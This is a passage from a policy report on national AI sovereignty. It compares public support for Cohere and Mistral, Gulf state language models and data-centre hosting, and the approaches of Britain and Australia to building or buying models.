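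That holds only if there would be no Canadian fallback without the public money. The government is supplying 23 per cent of the round. If other investors would have supplied that share instead, Cohere would have built much the same models anyway, and Canada has paid mainly for the promises about jobs, computing and headquarters. These promises are worth something, but the only penalty the government has published for breaking them is that it may withhold later instalments.

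State support for a single developer also has an opportunity cost. When Prime Minister Carney launched the national AI strategy in June 2026, he admitted that Canada was among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The strategy set aside C$500 million to help businesses adopt it, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). It also put C$500 million into a fund for start-ups and C$700 million into subsidies for computing. Five months later, the government committed more to one company than to any one of these measures.

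### Public support for Mistral

France has supported Mistral through contracts and through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, but has made no equivalent of the C$1.6 billion purchase. Bpifrance, already a shareholder, took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). It invested again in September 2026, when Mistral raised €3 billion.

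Other public investors joined that last round. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund was one of its three leaders, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg became a shareholder. Mistral's announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), lists more than 20 investors but not how much each one invested, so the size of the French state's stake isn't public.

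The main contract is with the armed forces ministry, which announced a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives its services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. Agreements like these give the state a customer's rights, and they probably do more to keep government work running without interruption than a small shareholding could.

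French investors have not led Mistral's main funding rounds:

| Date | Amount raised | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea), with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund |

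ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and became its largest shareholder, according to the investor-research site Sacra's *Mistral*. It bought about 11 per cent of the company at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The 2026 investors together bought about 14 per cent at a valuation of €21 billion.

Mistral's finances have improved quickly. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the company would reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026 (Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). It has more than 125 large customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and its sales are growing fastest in Asia and North America.

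### Mistral's computers and models

Mistral is putting a large share of its money into data centres. Mealha (2026) reports in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* that it is spending €4 billion on them, with one running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. At Leicht's price per chip, €4 billion would buy about 45,000 to 50,000 chips, under 2 per cent of the 3 million in his frontier project. Mistral wants a gigawatt of European capacity by 2030, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, plans eventually to rely entirely on capacity the company builds itself.

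Some of that capacity will serve Microsoft, an American company. In July 2026 it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing, and it will offer Mistral's models in its own products. The deal gives Mistral a dependable income for its data centres, but if computing ran short, a French ministry might have to compete with Microsoft for chips in France.

Mistral's flagship language model in September 2026 was Medium 3.5. It beats models several times its size on popular coding benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026). This suggests that it is cheap to run for what it can do. It doesn't show that Medium 3.5 is close to the frontier, because the strongest models are outside the size range compared, and public coding tests make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are.

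The last firm placing is from Epoch AI's index, where Mistral's Medium 3 was at least six months behind in May 2025 and slightly weaker than free Chinese models. Mistral's resources give little reason to think it has overtaken them since. It has raised a little over $7.5 billion in total, while Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 alone. Medium 3.5 may well be a good choice for a ministry that wants a European model on its own servers, but a ministry that wants the strongest downloadable model would probably have to choose a Chinese one.

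### The argument in France

Some of Mistral's critics think it is too small. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* describes the latest round as an answer to concerns that the company was falling impossibly far behind, but StorageNewsletter's editors still ask whether it can grow fast enough to compete with American rivals. Other critics worry about how it funds its growth. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asks how far a "French champion" with American, Asian and Gulf investors still controls its own capital.

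Mistral can't easily satisfy both groups, since the money that would make it larger is mostly foreign. It answers Boero's question by arguing that ownership matters less when customers hold the weights. A company that runs a downloaded Mistral model on its own servers doesn't depend on Mistral's shareholders. Bergqvist answers the doubters by arguing that Europe needs its own provider, however small, because politics already affects who gets access to AI.

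Of Mistral's models, the reply about weights covers only those already published. It also applies to any other open-weight model, including a Chinese or American one, so it is a reason to use open weights rather than for the French state to support Mistral in particular.

### What each government would control in a crisis

Governments own small stakes in both companies, so in a crisis their control would depend mostly on laws, contracts and what they already had on their own computers:

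| Event | Canada and Cohere | France and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company tries to buy the developer | Cabinet can block the sale on national-security grounds; Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada | The economy minister can refuse approval |
| The developer fails | The government can hold back unpaid instalments; agencies keep any copies they are licensed to run | Anyone can keep running published models |
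| The United States stops chip exports | Chips already in Canada keep working | Chips already in Europe keep working, but Microsoft uses some of them |

Takeovers are the easiest of these to prevent. The Investment Canada Act lets the federal cabinet block foreign purchases that threaten national security, and France requires approval for foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI. Both governments can use these powers without owning shares in the developer. However, the laws don't stop an American company from hiring a developer's research team, which may be the developer's most valuable asset.

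The failure of either company would be harder to manage. If Cohere went bankrupt, Canada could lose everything it had paid in, because shareholders are paid last. Cohere has not publicly promised the government a copy of the weights or the right to keep developing them. France is better protected for Mistral's open models, which would remain available if the company failed. But Mistral has borrowed to build its data centres, and lenders might take those over. To be sure of a fallback, a government needs its own copy of the current model, the legal right to modify it, and people who know how. A contract can secure the copy and the right to modify it for less money than a shareholding can.

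Public investment does least to reduce both developers' dependence on Nvidia chips. Nvidia owns shares in both companies, but a supplier's commercial interest did not help Anthropic's customers in June. If Washington stopped chip sales to them, both companies would have to give up their plans to train larger models.

### Cheaper training or fear of dependence

Officials in both countries talk about dependence and rarely mention the falling price of training. Carney presented the Cohere stake as a way to gain choice and security, and said sovereignty now depends on being able to build and govern AI "on our own terms". He said Canada would not wait for people it doesn't know or trust to decide the future of AI. President Macron called Mistral's September funding round a "third way in AI", according to Gear Live (2026).

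When Canadian ministers discuss costs, they worry that they are too high. The compute strategy exists because Canadian companies could not get enough affordable computing, and Carney justified the stake by arguing that Cohere had to grow "bigger and faster". This approach is the opposite of waiting for last year's capability to become cheap. The falling price of a fixed capability still matters, because it is why a company with a small fraction of Anthropic's budget can sell anything useful.

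The June 2026 cut-off does not explain Canada's policy either, because Joly had promised to build a champion the previous autumn. The national strategy, which warned that critical parts of Canada's AI industry could end up under foreign control, also came out eight days before the order to Anthropic. The order probably made the Cohere purchase easier to defend. It was a selling point for Mistral, and Bergqvist alluded to it when he announced the new funding.

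Canada and France also had motives besides fear of dependence. In 2024 Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, told Cohere's staff that she wanted to create conditions "that keep you here at home" (Government of Canada, *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). Solomon still describes the stake mainly as a way to stop good companies leaving. According to Chatham House, France's AI strategy aims to make the country an AI "powerhouse" and to lead in a limited number of scientific fields.

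Politicians choose public reasons with voters in mind, so these statements are weak evidence of their actual reasons. The terms of the Canadian deal are better evidence. Cohere's published promises cover jobs, computing, research and a headquarters, and none guarantees that the government could keep using Cohere's models in an emergency. Judging by these terms, Canada has made an industrial investment that might also provide a fallback. If security was the main purpose, the most important terms are either missing from the deal or among those the government has declined to publish.

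## The Gulf states: state-funded developers with capital and energy

Governments and ruling families control the main AI developers in the Gulf, so these states rely less on outside shareholders than Canada or France do. They also have cheap energy and a great deal of capital. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that in one recent record year, the seven largest Gulf funds accounted for 43 per cent of the money that sovereign funds invested worldwide.

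The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have each trained at least one language model from scratch. Only the UAE still does so for its largest models:

| Model | Country and date | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, up to 180 billion parameters | UAE, 2023 | From scratch |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | UAE, December 2025 | From scratch |
| K2-Horizon, up to 375 billion | UAE, September 2026 | From scratch |
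| Jais 3, up to 375 billion | UAE, November 2026 | K2-Horizon |
| ALLaM, up to 70 billion | Saudi Arabia, 2024 | Existing models, except for one small version |
| humain-m3 | Saudi Arabia, September 2026 | MiniMax-M3 (China) |
| Fanar Star, 7 billion | Qatar, January 2025 | From scratch |
| Fanar-27B, 27 billion | Qatar, March 2026 | Google's Gemma 3 |

### Emirati models trained from scratch

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, made the UAE's early models, which *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes. Its recent models are smaller. In *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), TII announced a 7-billion-parameter model and a family of Arabic models. The largest Arabic model has 34 billion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII’s Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*. That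 leaderboard scores the probability a model gives to each multiple-choice answer, a method that *Jais 3* (2026), by a rival Emirati team, argues is poorly suited to modern reasoning models.

The larger effort is at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which set up its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the institute's first big model outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the much larger Qwen3-235B. In September 2026 the institute released K2-Horizon, a family of six models, along with the training data and code.

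The figures in *K2-Horizon* (2026) allow a rough estimate of the training cost. The largest model uses about 23.6 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than for DeepSeek V3. At 25 per cent utilisation, this would take about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $6–8 million at $2.25 to $2.95 an hour. The 32-billion-parameter model cost almost twice as much, because it uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. The six runs together cost roughly $23–31 million, excluding the final reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. If the institute spent as much on experiments relative to its training runs as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, its R&D compute cost $100–320 million.

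One of the six models was cheaper to train because it uses fewer than 5 billion of its 36 billion parameters at a time. Training it took about a seventh of the computing used for the 32-billion-parameter model. Near the end of pre-training, it trailed that model by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. The institute published the method, so other developers can use it.

On most tests of programming and multi-step office work, the largest model came first or second in a group of open-weight models that included Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and MiniMax's M3. On one test of using software tools, it beat Terra, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and came close to another version, Luna. It did worse on expert-level science. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives it an independent score of 31, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models.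 This is a modest achievement, since a government choosing a model to download would consider only the best free ones.

In July, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier. If the Emirati model K2-Horizon is roughly equal to GLM-5.2, it was eight or nine months behind when it came out, and probably further behind in science. That gap is much smaller than the 16 to 20 months estimated earlier for a national project with a $10 million training run. K2-Horizon's larger budget helps explain the difference, as does its training data. Existing AI models wrote about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the institute's main collection, and training on such text has much the same effect as distillation.

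MBZUAI has also used the base model, K2-Horizon, to build Jais 3, a family of Arabic models developed with the American chipmaker Cerebras. The previous version, Jais 2, was trained from scratch. Adapting K2-Horizon raised average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, and the largest Jais 3 model is competitive in Arabic with Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's mid-range models.

The Jais team avoided the tokenizer problem that held back SEA-LION in Tamil, because about a quarter of the text used to design K2-Horizon's tokenizer was Arabic and it therefore encodes Arabic efficiently. The team could also mix in K2-Horizon's own training data to keep the model from losing its other skills, which is impossible when a developer publishes only the weights. Both advantages come from adapting a fully open model, though, so a Saudi or Qatari team could adapt K2-Horizon on the same terms without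 having paid for its development.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar turn to foreign models

Saudi Arabia's data authority, SDAIA, has tried both methods. *ALLaM* (2024) includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and others adapted from existing models by adding Arabic to their vocabulary. The scores below are percentages, measured before fine-tuning:

| ALLaM version | Arabic general knowledge | Arabic mathematics |
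|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, from scratch | 44.5 | 25.5 |
| 7 billion, adapted | 41.5 | 11.5 |
| 13 billion, adapted | 51.5 | 17.3 |
| 70 billion, adapted | 59.2 | 38.7 |

At the same size, the model trained from scratch performed better than the adapted one. But adapting an existing model let the team start from one ten times larger, and the resulting model performed better still.

HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's main sovereign fund, put a later ALLaM model with 34 billion parameters into its public chatbot. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, found the model strong in Arabic, but the test covered only 23 prompts, and other AI models judged the answers.

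In September 2026, HUMAIN announced humain-m3, a model it commissioned from MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) calls it the first large model designed specifically for Arabic. That is wrong, because the first Jais models came out in 2023.

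Buying a finished model from a foreign developer teaches local engineers little about making the next one. It also adds a second government that could interrupt supply. MiniMax and DeepSeek needed clearance under China's AI export controls, which they received in October (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). HUMAIN could keep running its current model if Beijing withdrew the clearance, but it might have to find another supplier for the next one.

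Qatar's communications ministry sponsors Fanar, a set of Arabic AI systems built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. *Fanar* (2025) reports that the institute trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes its successor, which the institute built by further pre-training Google's Gemma 3. The institute treats sovereignty as a design principle and runs the whole system without outside providers. That protects its data and service, but the new model is still based on an American company's model.

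Cost doesn't explain Qatar's change of approach. On the same assumptions as for K2-Horizon, computing for the first Fanar run would have cost less than $150,000. Pre-training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $6–8 million, which the Qatari state could easily afford. But Qatar would struggle to match the data and years of experiments that Google had already put into Gemma.

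### Hosting other countries' computing

Gulf governments also want to rent data centers to foreign AI companies. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads work on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented the campus as part of a partnership between the two governments. The first stage is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion. Two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts are finished and being prepared for use (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

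Stargate UAE is much larger than the country's own model-training projects. At Leicht's price per installed chip, a fifth of a $30 billion project would pay for 60,000 to 65,000 chips, enough to repeat all six K2-Horizon training runs in about a week.

Hosting is meant to bring in export income as oil revenue declines, and it also makes American companies depend on the host. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a possible export business. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has the same ambition and plans more than six gigawatts of capacity. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports that HUMAIN will set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere's next models. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* puts the cost of a gigawatt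 at $30–50 billion, so 50 megawatts represents $1.5–2.5 billion of equipment and buildings. That is more than the C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) of computing that Cohere promised to add in Canada. Cohere, which Canada supports for the sake of independence, may therefore do much of its training in Saudi Arabia.

HUMAIN's plans far exceed its funding. It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). That is about one per cent of what six gigawatts would cost.

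### American conditions on chips

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The US Commerce Department has approved chip purchases by G42 and HUMAIN (TechRound).

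The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in its primer *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that such deals clearly benefit the United States because they tie Gulf states to American technology and direct Gulf money to American companies. More Gulf money may follow, as regional funds have reportedly discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

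The terms Reuters reported do not guarantee that new models will arrive at the same time as in the United States, which Leicht would want in exchange for hosting. Owning shares in OpenAI would not guarantee this either, since Anthropic's investors could not stop the June order.

Washington can also change the conditions after the data centres are built. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The announcement came as President Trump prepared to meet Xi Jinping (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)), in talks that do not include the Gulf states.

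Of Chatham House's four strategies, the UAE has chosen to align with a superpower, while Saudi Arabia is hedging. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. The November rule makes hedging harder, because HUMAIN's American suppliers would need a licence to send it more chips if it rented a large number to MiniMax.

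### What cheap power is worth

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, tests whether countries with cheap electricity can use it to export computing. Its model estimates what an hour of computing costs in each of 85 countries, counting electricity, hardware and buildings, and corrects for energy subsidies that make some countries look cheaper than they are. It then adds the costs of selling to a foreign customer, including those from slower connections over long distances and a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost that buyers attach to relying on a country they don't fully trust.

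Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost of producing computing power, and every country pays much the same for it, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. If an hour on a chip costs $2.00 to provide, about $1.80 of that is hardware, and even free electricity and buildings would save only 20 cents. If a less trusted operator has to pay investors ten percentage points more a year than a large American cloud company does, its costs rise by 29 cents an hour. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

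Nearly all the export potential of the low-cost developing countries disappears once the model includes distrust among buyers in rich countries. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest producer in the model, has only five megawatts of installed capacity. Lokshin concludes that countries need credible institutions, stable rules and access to finance more than cheap power.

This result helps explain why the Gulf has succeeded where other energy-rich countries have not. Its sovereign funds can supply the finance and wait a long time for returns. Its agreements with Washington provide some of the trust, at least for American customers. Cheap energy may be the least important of its advantages. But political trust is easier to lose than gas reserves, and the 2026 war weakened it.

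### The war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that appeared to show its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

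Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the strikes. The American order against Anthropic interrupted Fable 5 for 18 days. For agencies that kept their systems in Gulf data centres, attacks on buildings therefore disrupted service for longer than restrictions on licences did. An agency can guard against both by keeping a copy of its model and data in another country. This is easy with K2-Horizon, because anyone may download it.

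The UAE is redesigning the larger campus, according to six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, including an American official and industry executives. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Reuters also reported that the authorities are considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains for military data. The first gigawatt should go ahead with some extra protection, and G42 says the work is on schedule.

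Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* forecasts that the capital cost of new Gulf data centres will rise by 15 to 20 per cent, as operators pay for stronger buildings, anti-drone systems and backup power. If that increase applied to the whole project, including chips, it would cancel most or all of the advantage a low-cost country has in Lokshin's model. If it applied only to buildings and power equipment, the price of computing would rise by perhaps two per cent.

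Private investors are reconsidering their exposure, while state funds have stayed committed. The Middle East Institute acknowledges that the war has strained Gulf budgets but argues that the case for investing still holds because state funds plan over generations. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, opposes moving computing out of the region. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, recalls that before the war Winter-Levy and a colleague had argued in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia risky places for critical data centres. The strikes proved them right about the danger, but so far they have mainly affected the design of the campus rather than the decision to build it.

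### What money has not removed

The UAE has enough money to avoid the funding problem that held back Mistral and Cohere for years. It can pay for several families of models at once without needing any of them to make a profit. It has also paid for talent, partly by hiring where researchers already live. MBZUAI's institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI (2026)). The California office gives it access to some of the world's best engineers, but leaves part of the team under American law.

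Experience is harder to acquire than staff. While training its largest model, the institute had to return to an earlier saved copy 40 times after the error rate jumped or something else went wrong. At one point it restarted the run more than 40 times from the same copy before engineers went further back and got past the problem. Engineers learn when to go further back by running large models, so the institute can now use knowledge that a team that buys its models would lack.

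Funding also does little to increase the supply of natural Arabic text. Natural web pages and books supplied only about 19 per cent of the text used to adapt K2-Horizon for Jais 3, because the team ran out of good material. It filled much of the gap with translations and synthetic text.

Chips remain the hardest limit to overcome. K2-Horizon was trained on Nvidia's H200, and the UAE's supply of newer chips depends on keeping its promises to Washington. ORF Middle East's *Technology Sovereignty After Conflict* argues that countries other than the United States and China can only "manage dependencies", and the Gulf's experience supports that. After an export ban, the UAE could still train models of K2-Horizon's size on the chips it already has, but no amount of money or electricity would let it keep up with the frontier.

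## The United Kingdom and Australia: how two governments have weighed building against buying

Neither Britain nor Australia has a state-built language model like the UAE's K2-Horizon. The British government considered one in 2023, rejected it, and has since funded computers, chips and start-ups instead. The Australian government is courting American developers and has left model-building to private companies.

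### The decision against BritGPT

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's briefing, describes the original aim as "safe and reliable" models that would rival ChatGPT and give the country "sovereign" capabilities. The press called the idea BritGPT. Tech Monitor reported that the budget had just provided £900 million for computing, but that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would not commit any of it to a national model.

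By the time the investor Ian Hogarth became chair, ministers were describing the taskforce's work mainly as safety research (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). A former member recalls in *Against Comparative Advantage* that "we decided that BritGPT was not a good use of taxpayer money". The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute.

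The essay gives no figures behind the decision, but later events support it. If the taskforce had matched GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, it would have beaten Mistral, which was still behind GPT-4 that April. But by January 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek R1, which was better than GPT-4, so the British model would have led the free ones for ten months at most. The decision did have a downside, because a team that began training models in 2023 would now have three years' experience.

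### A frontier developer in London

Google DeepMind, one of the world's strongest AI teams, develops the Gemini models and has its headquarters in London. But Google has owned it since 2014, so the British government can't run or change a Gemini model without an American company's permission. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals on the company's own staff. A similar order against Google would shut DeepMind's British researchers out of models they had helped to build.

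DeepMind makes London a good place to find AI engineers, but a public lab would have to compete with Google's pay to hire them.

The British government has signed cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found that Britain's partnerships with big technology companies give it access to their products without building domestic capability, and warned of "managed dependence". British customers lost access to Fable 5 in June despite the government's agreement with Anthropic.

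### Computers, chips and start-ups

The Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up in 2025 under the venture capitalist James Wise, runs much of the newer spending. Its remit includes support for frontier models, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). The largest commitments since then come from the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), and the table also includes the unit's own fund and purchasing scheme:

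| Commitment | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| New public supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million | A machine that combines several kinds of chip, including £400 million of specialised ones |
| Rest of the hardware plan | About £350 million | Chip research, training for engineers and a venture fund |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Shares in start-ups, usually £1–10 million at a time |
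| Sovereign AI purchasing scheme | £180 million | Contracts with small companies for public-sector tools |

None of these pays for a national model, and the fund has favoured hardware. Its first shareholding, in April 2026, was in Callosum, which the UK government describes as building a new kind of AI infrastructure. In August it invested in a chip start-up (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November it backed another chip designer, Fractile, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Canada's stake in Cohere, announced in October 2026 and worth up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion), is larger than the whole British fund.

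British companies can apply for time on public supercomputers to train models. Cosine, one of six start-ups given time in April, is working with BT, HSBC and BAE on a model called Lumen Sovereign (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Cosine will train the model on Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol.

Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, which supply about 47 million chip-hours a year. If they are as fast as the chips DeepSeek used, the whole machine could repeat the $10 million R1 run in about five weeks. The experiments and other development around such a run would occupy the machine for between five months and a year. Britain therefore already owns enough computing power for a modest fallback model.

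The government has chosen to share that computing widely. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 start-ups asked for 67 million chip-hours in three months, almost a year and a half of Isambard-AI's entire output. The fund responded by doubling the computing available to start-ups, but it advertises a maximum of 1 million chip-hours each. That is plenty for adapting a model, since Singapore's team used about 76,000 to adapt Llama, but it is less than a quarter of what the R1 run needs.

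It seems unlikely that Lumen Sovereign will be a frontier model, as Cosine's backers call it, given how little compute Cosine will have. At the late-November rent of $2.95 per GPU-hour, a year of Isambard-AI's full capacity would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent about 29 times as much on R&D compute in 2025. By the earlier calculation, a developer with a $140 million compute budget would trail the leaders by about fifteen months, and Cosine will have only part of the machine.

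In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, gives two other reasons for the lack of British models: expensive energy and the government's decision to side with copyright holders against AI developers. Lokshin's figures weaken the energy argument, since they put hardware at about 90 per cent of the cost of computing. Copyright is a more serious obstacle and helped persuade Singapore to stop training from scratch, although Switzerland built Apertus within the same limits.

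### What the June cut-off changed in Britain

The government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April and published its hardware plan on 8 June 2026, four days before the order to Anthropic. The cut-off therefore prompted neither, although it gave their supporters a better argument. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls the cut-off the entire case for sovereign AI, because a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch". The university hosts Isambard-AI, so it gains from public spending on computers.

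MPs on the House of Commons science committee drew a different lesson, warning in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies", as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee's central concern is that owning computers does not guarantee access to the best models. This is a fair criticism of a programme that buys mostly computers, since Isambard-AI can't restore access to a model that an American company has switched off.

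The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, also wants a clearer policy. It wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in July, and Koopman (2026) reported the letter in October in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. The council asked the government to decide where dependence is acceptable and to put one official in charge of investment decisions. It also proposed trials of British models in healthcare and national security, with time on public supercomputers, while the state kept its access to leading foreign systems. It asked ministers to consider the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for an open-source British model.

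Technology executives asked for far more money in an open letter published at the end of September (Woollacott 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The £20 billion they requested is roughly a twentieth of Leicht's budget for a frontier project and many times the cost of a fallback, so its value would depend on how the government divided it between models, chips and other uses.

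Andy Burnham reorganised the government in July after becoming prime minister. He broke up the science and technology department, gave Narayan a seat in the Cabinet and set up an AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Lord Vallance, a former science minister, chairs the taskforce. The change puts one body closer to the decision the council asked for, but it doesn't settle whether to build.

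Two small contracts came closest to providing a fallback. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), published on 2 December, announced them as the first two awards from the purchasing scheme. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to run leading open-weight models for the government on British computers, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap one supplier's models for another's without replacing the software underneath. Together the contracts cost less than one per cent as much as the new supercomputer, but they would have been more useful than it on the day of the June order.

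### Australia's preference for hosting

The Australian government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relies mainly on existing laws instead of new mandatory rules for high-risk AI. It supports data centres, wider adoption and an AI Safety Institute, but does not fund a national language model. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also looked for gains in helping organisations use AI. In an inquiry that year, it estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years.

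In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national framework covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). These four subjects do not include a domestic model. A new Office of AI will coordinate the government's response, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026).

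Australian officials want American companies to train frontier models in Australia. The government's cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to do so, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Private companies are already spending far more on data centres in the country than anyone is spending on an Australian model. Amazon, for example, said in 2025 that it would invest A$20 billion by 2029.

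Training a model in Australia would not guarantee Australians access to it. The June order applied according to customers' nationality, so Australians would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had trained it in Australia. Unless Australia also wins the guarantee of equal access that Leicht recommends, hosting will bring it little more than jobs and rent.

Copyright could also be an obstacle. The Productivity Commission had raised the idea of an exception letting developers train on protected works, but the government ruled it out in October 2025. If Clegg is right about Britain, Australia is inviting developers while keeping a rule that deters them. Albanese's framework reopened the subject, and its terms may matter more to Anthropic and OpenAI than any encouragement from the cyber chief.

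Local companies want the government to buy from them instead. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that in October they and other experts told a Senate committee that the government should use every means available, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The companies that would win those contracts would benefit from this change, but they are right that the present policy gives Australian engineers little practice at training models.

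The Lowy Institute's *Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds* places the dispute within Australia's decades-long effort to share technology with its allies while keeping control of its own systems. Australia can mark a document AUSTEO, for Australian eyes only, but the label doesn't determine who controls a model trained on it. A defence department could therefore protect its files perfectly and still depend on a foreign company for the system built with them.

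### Australian models

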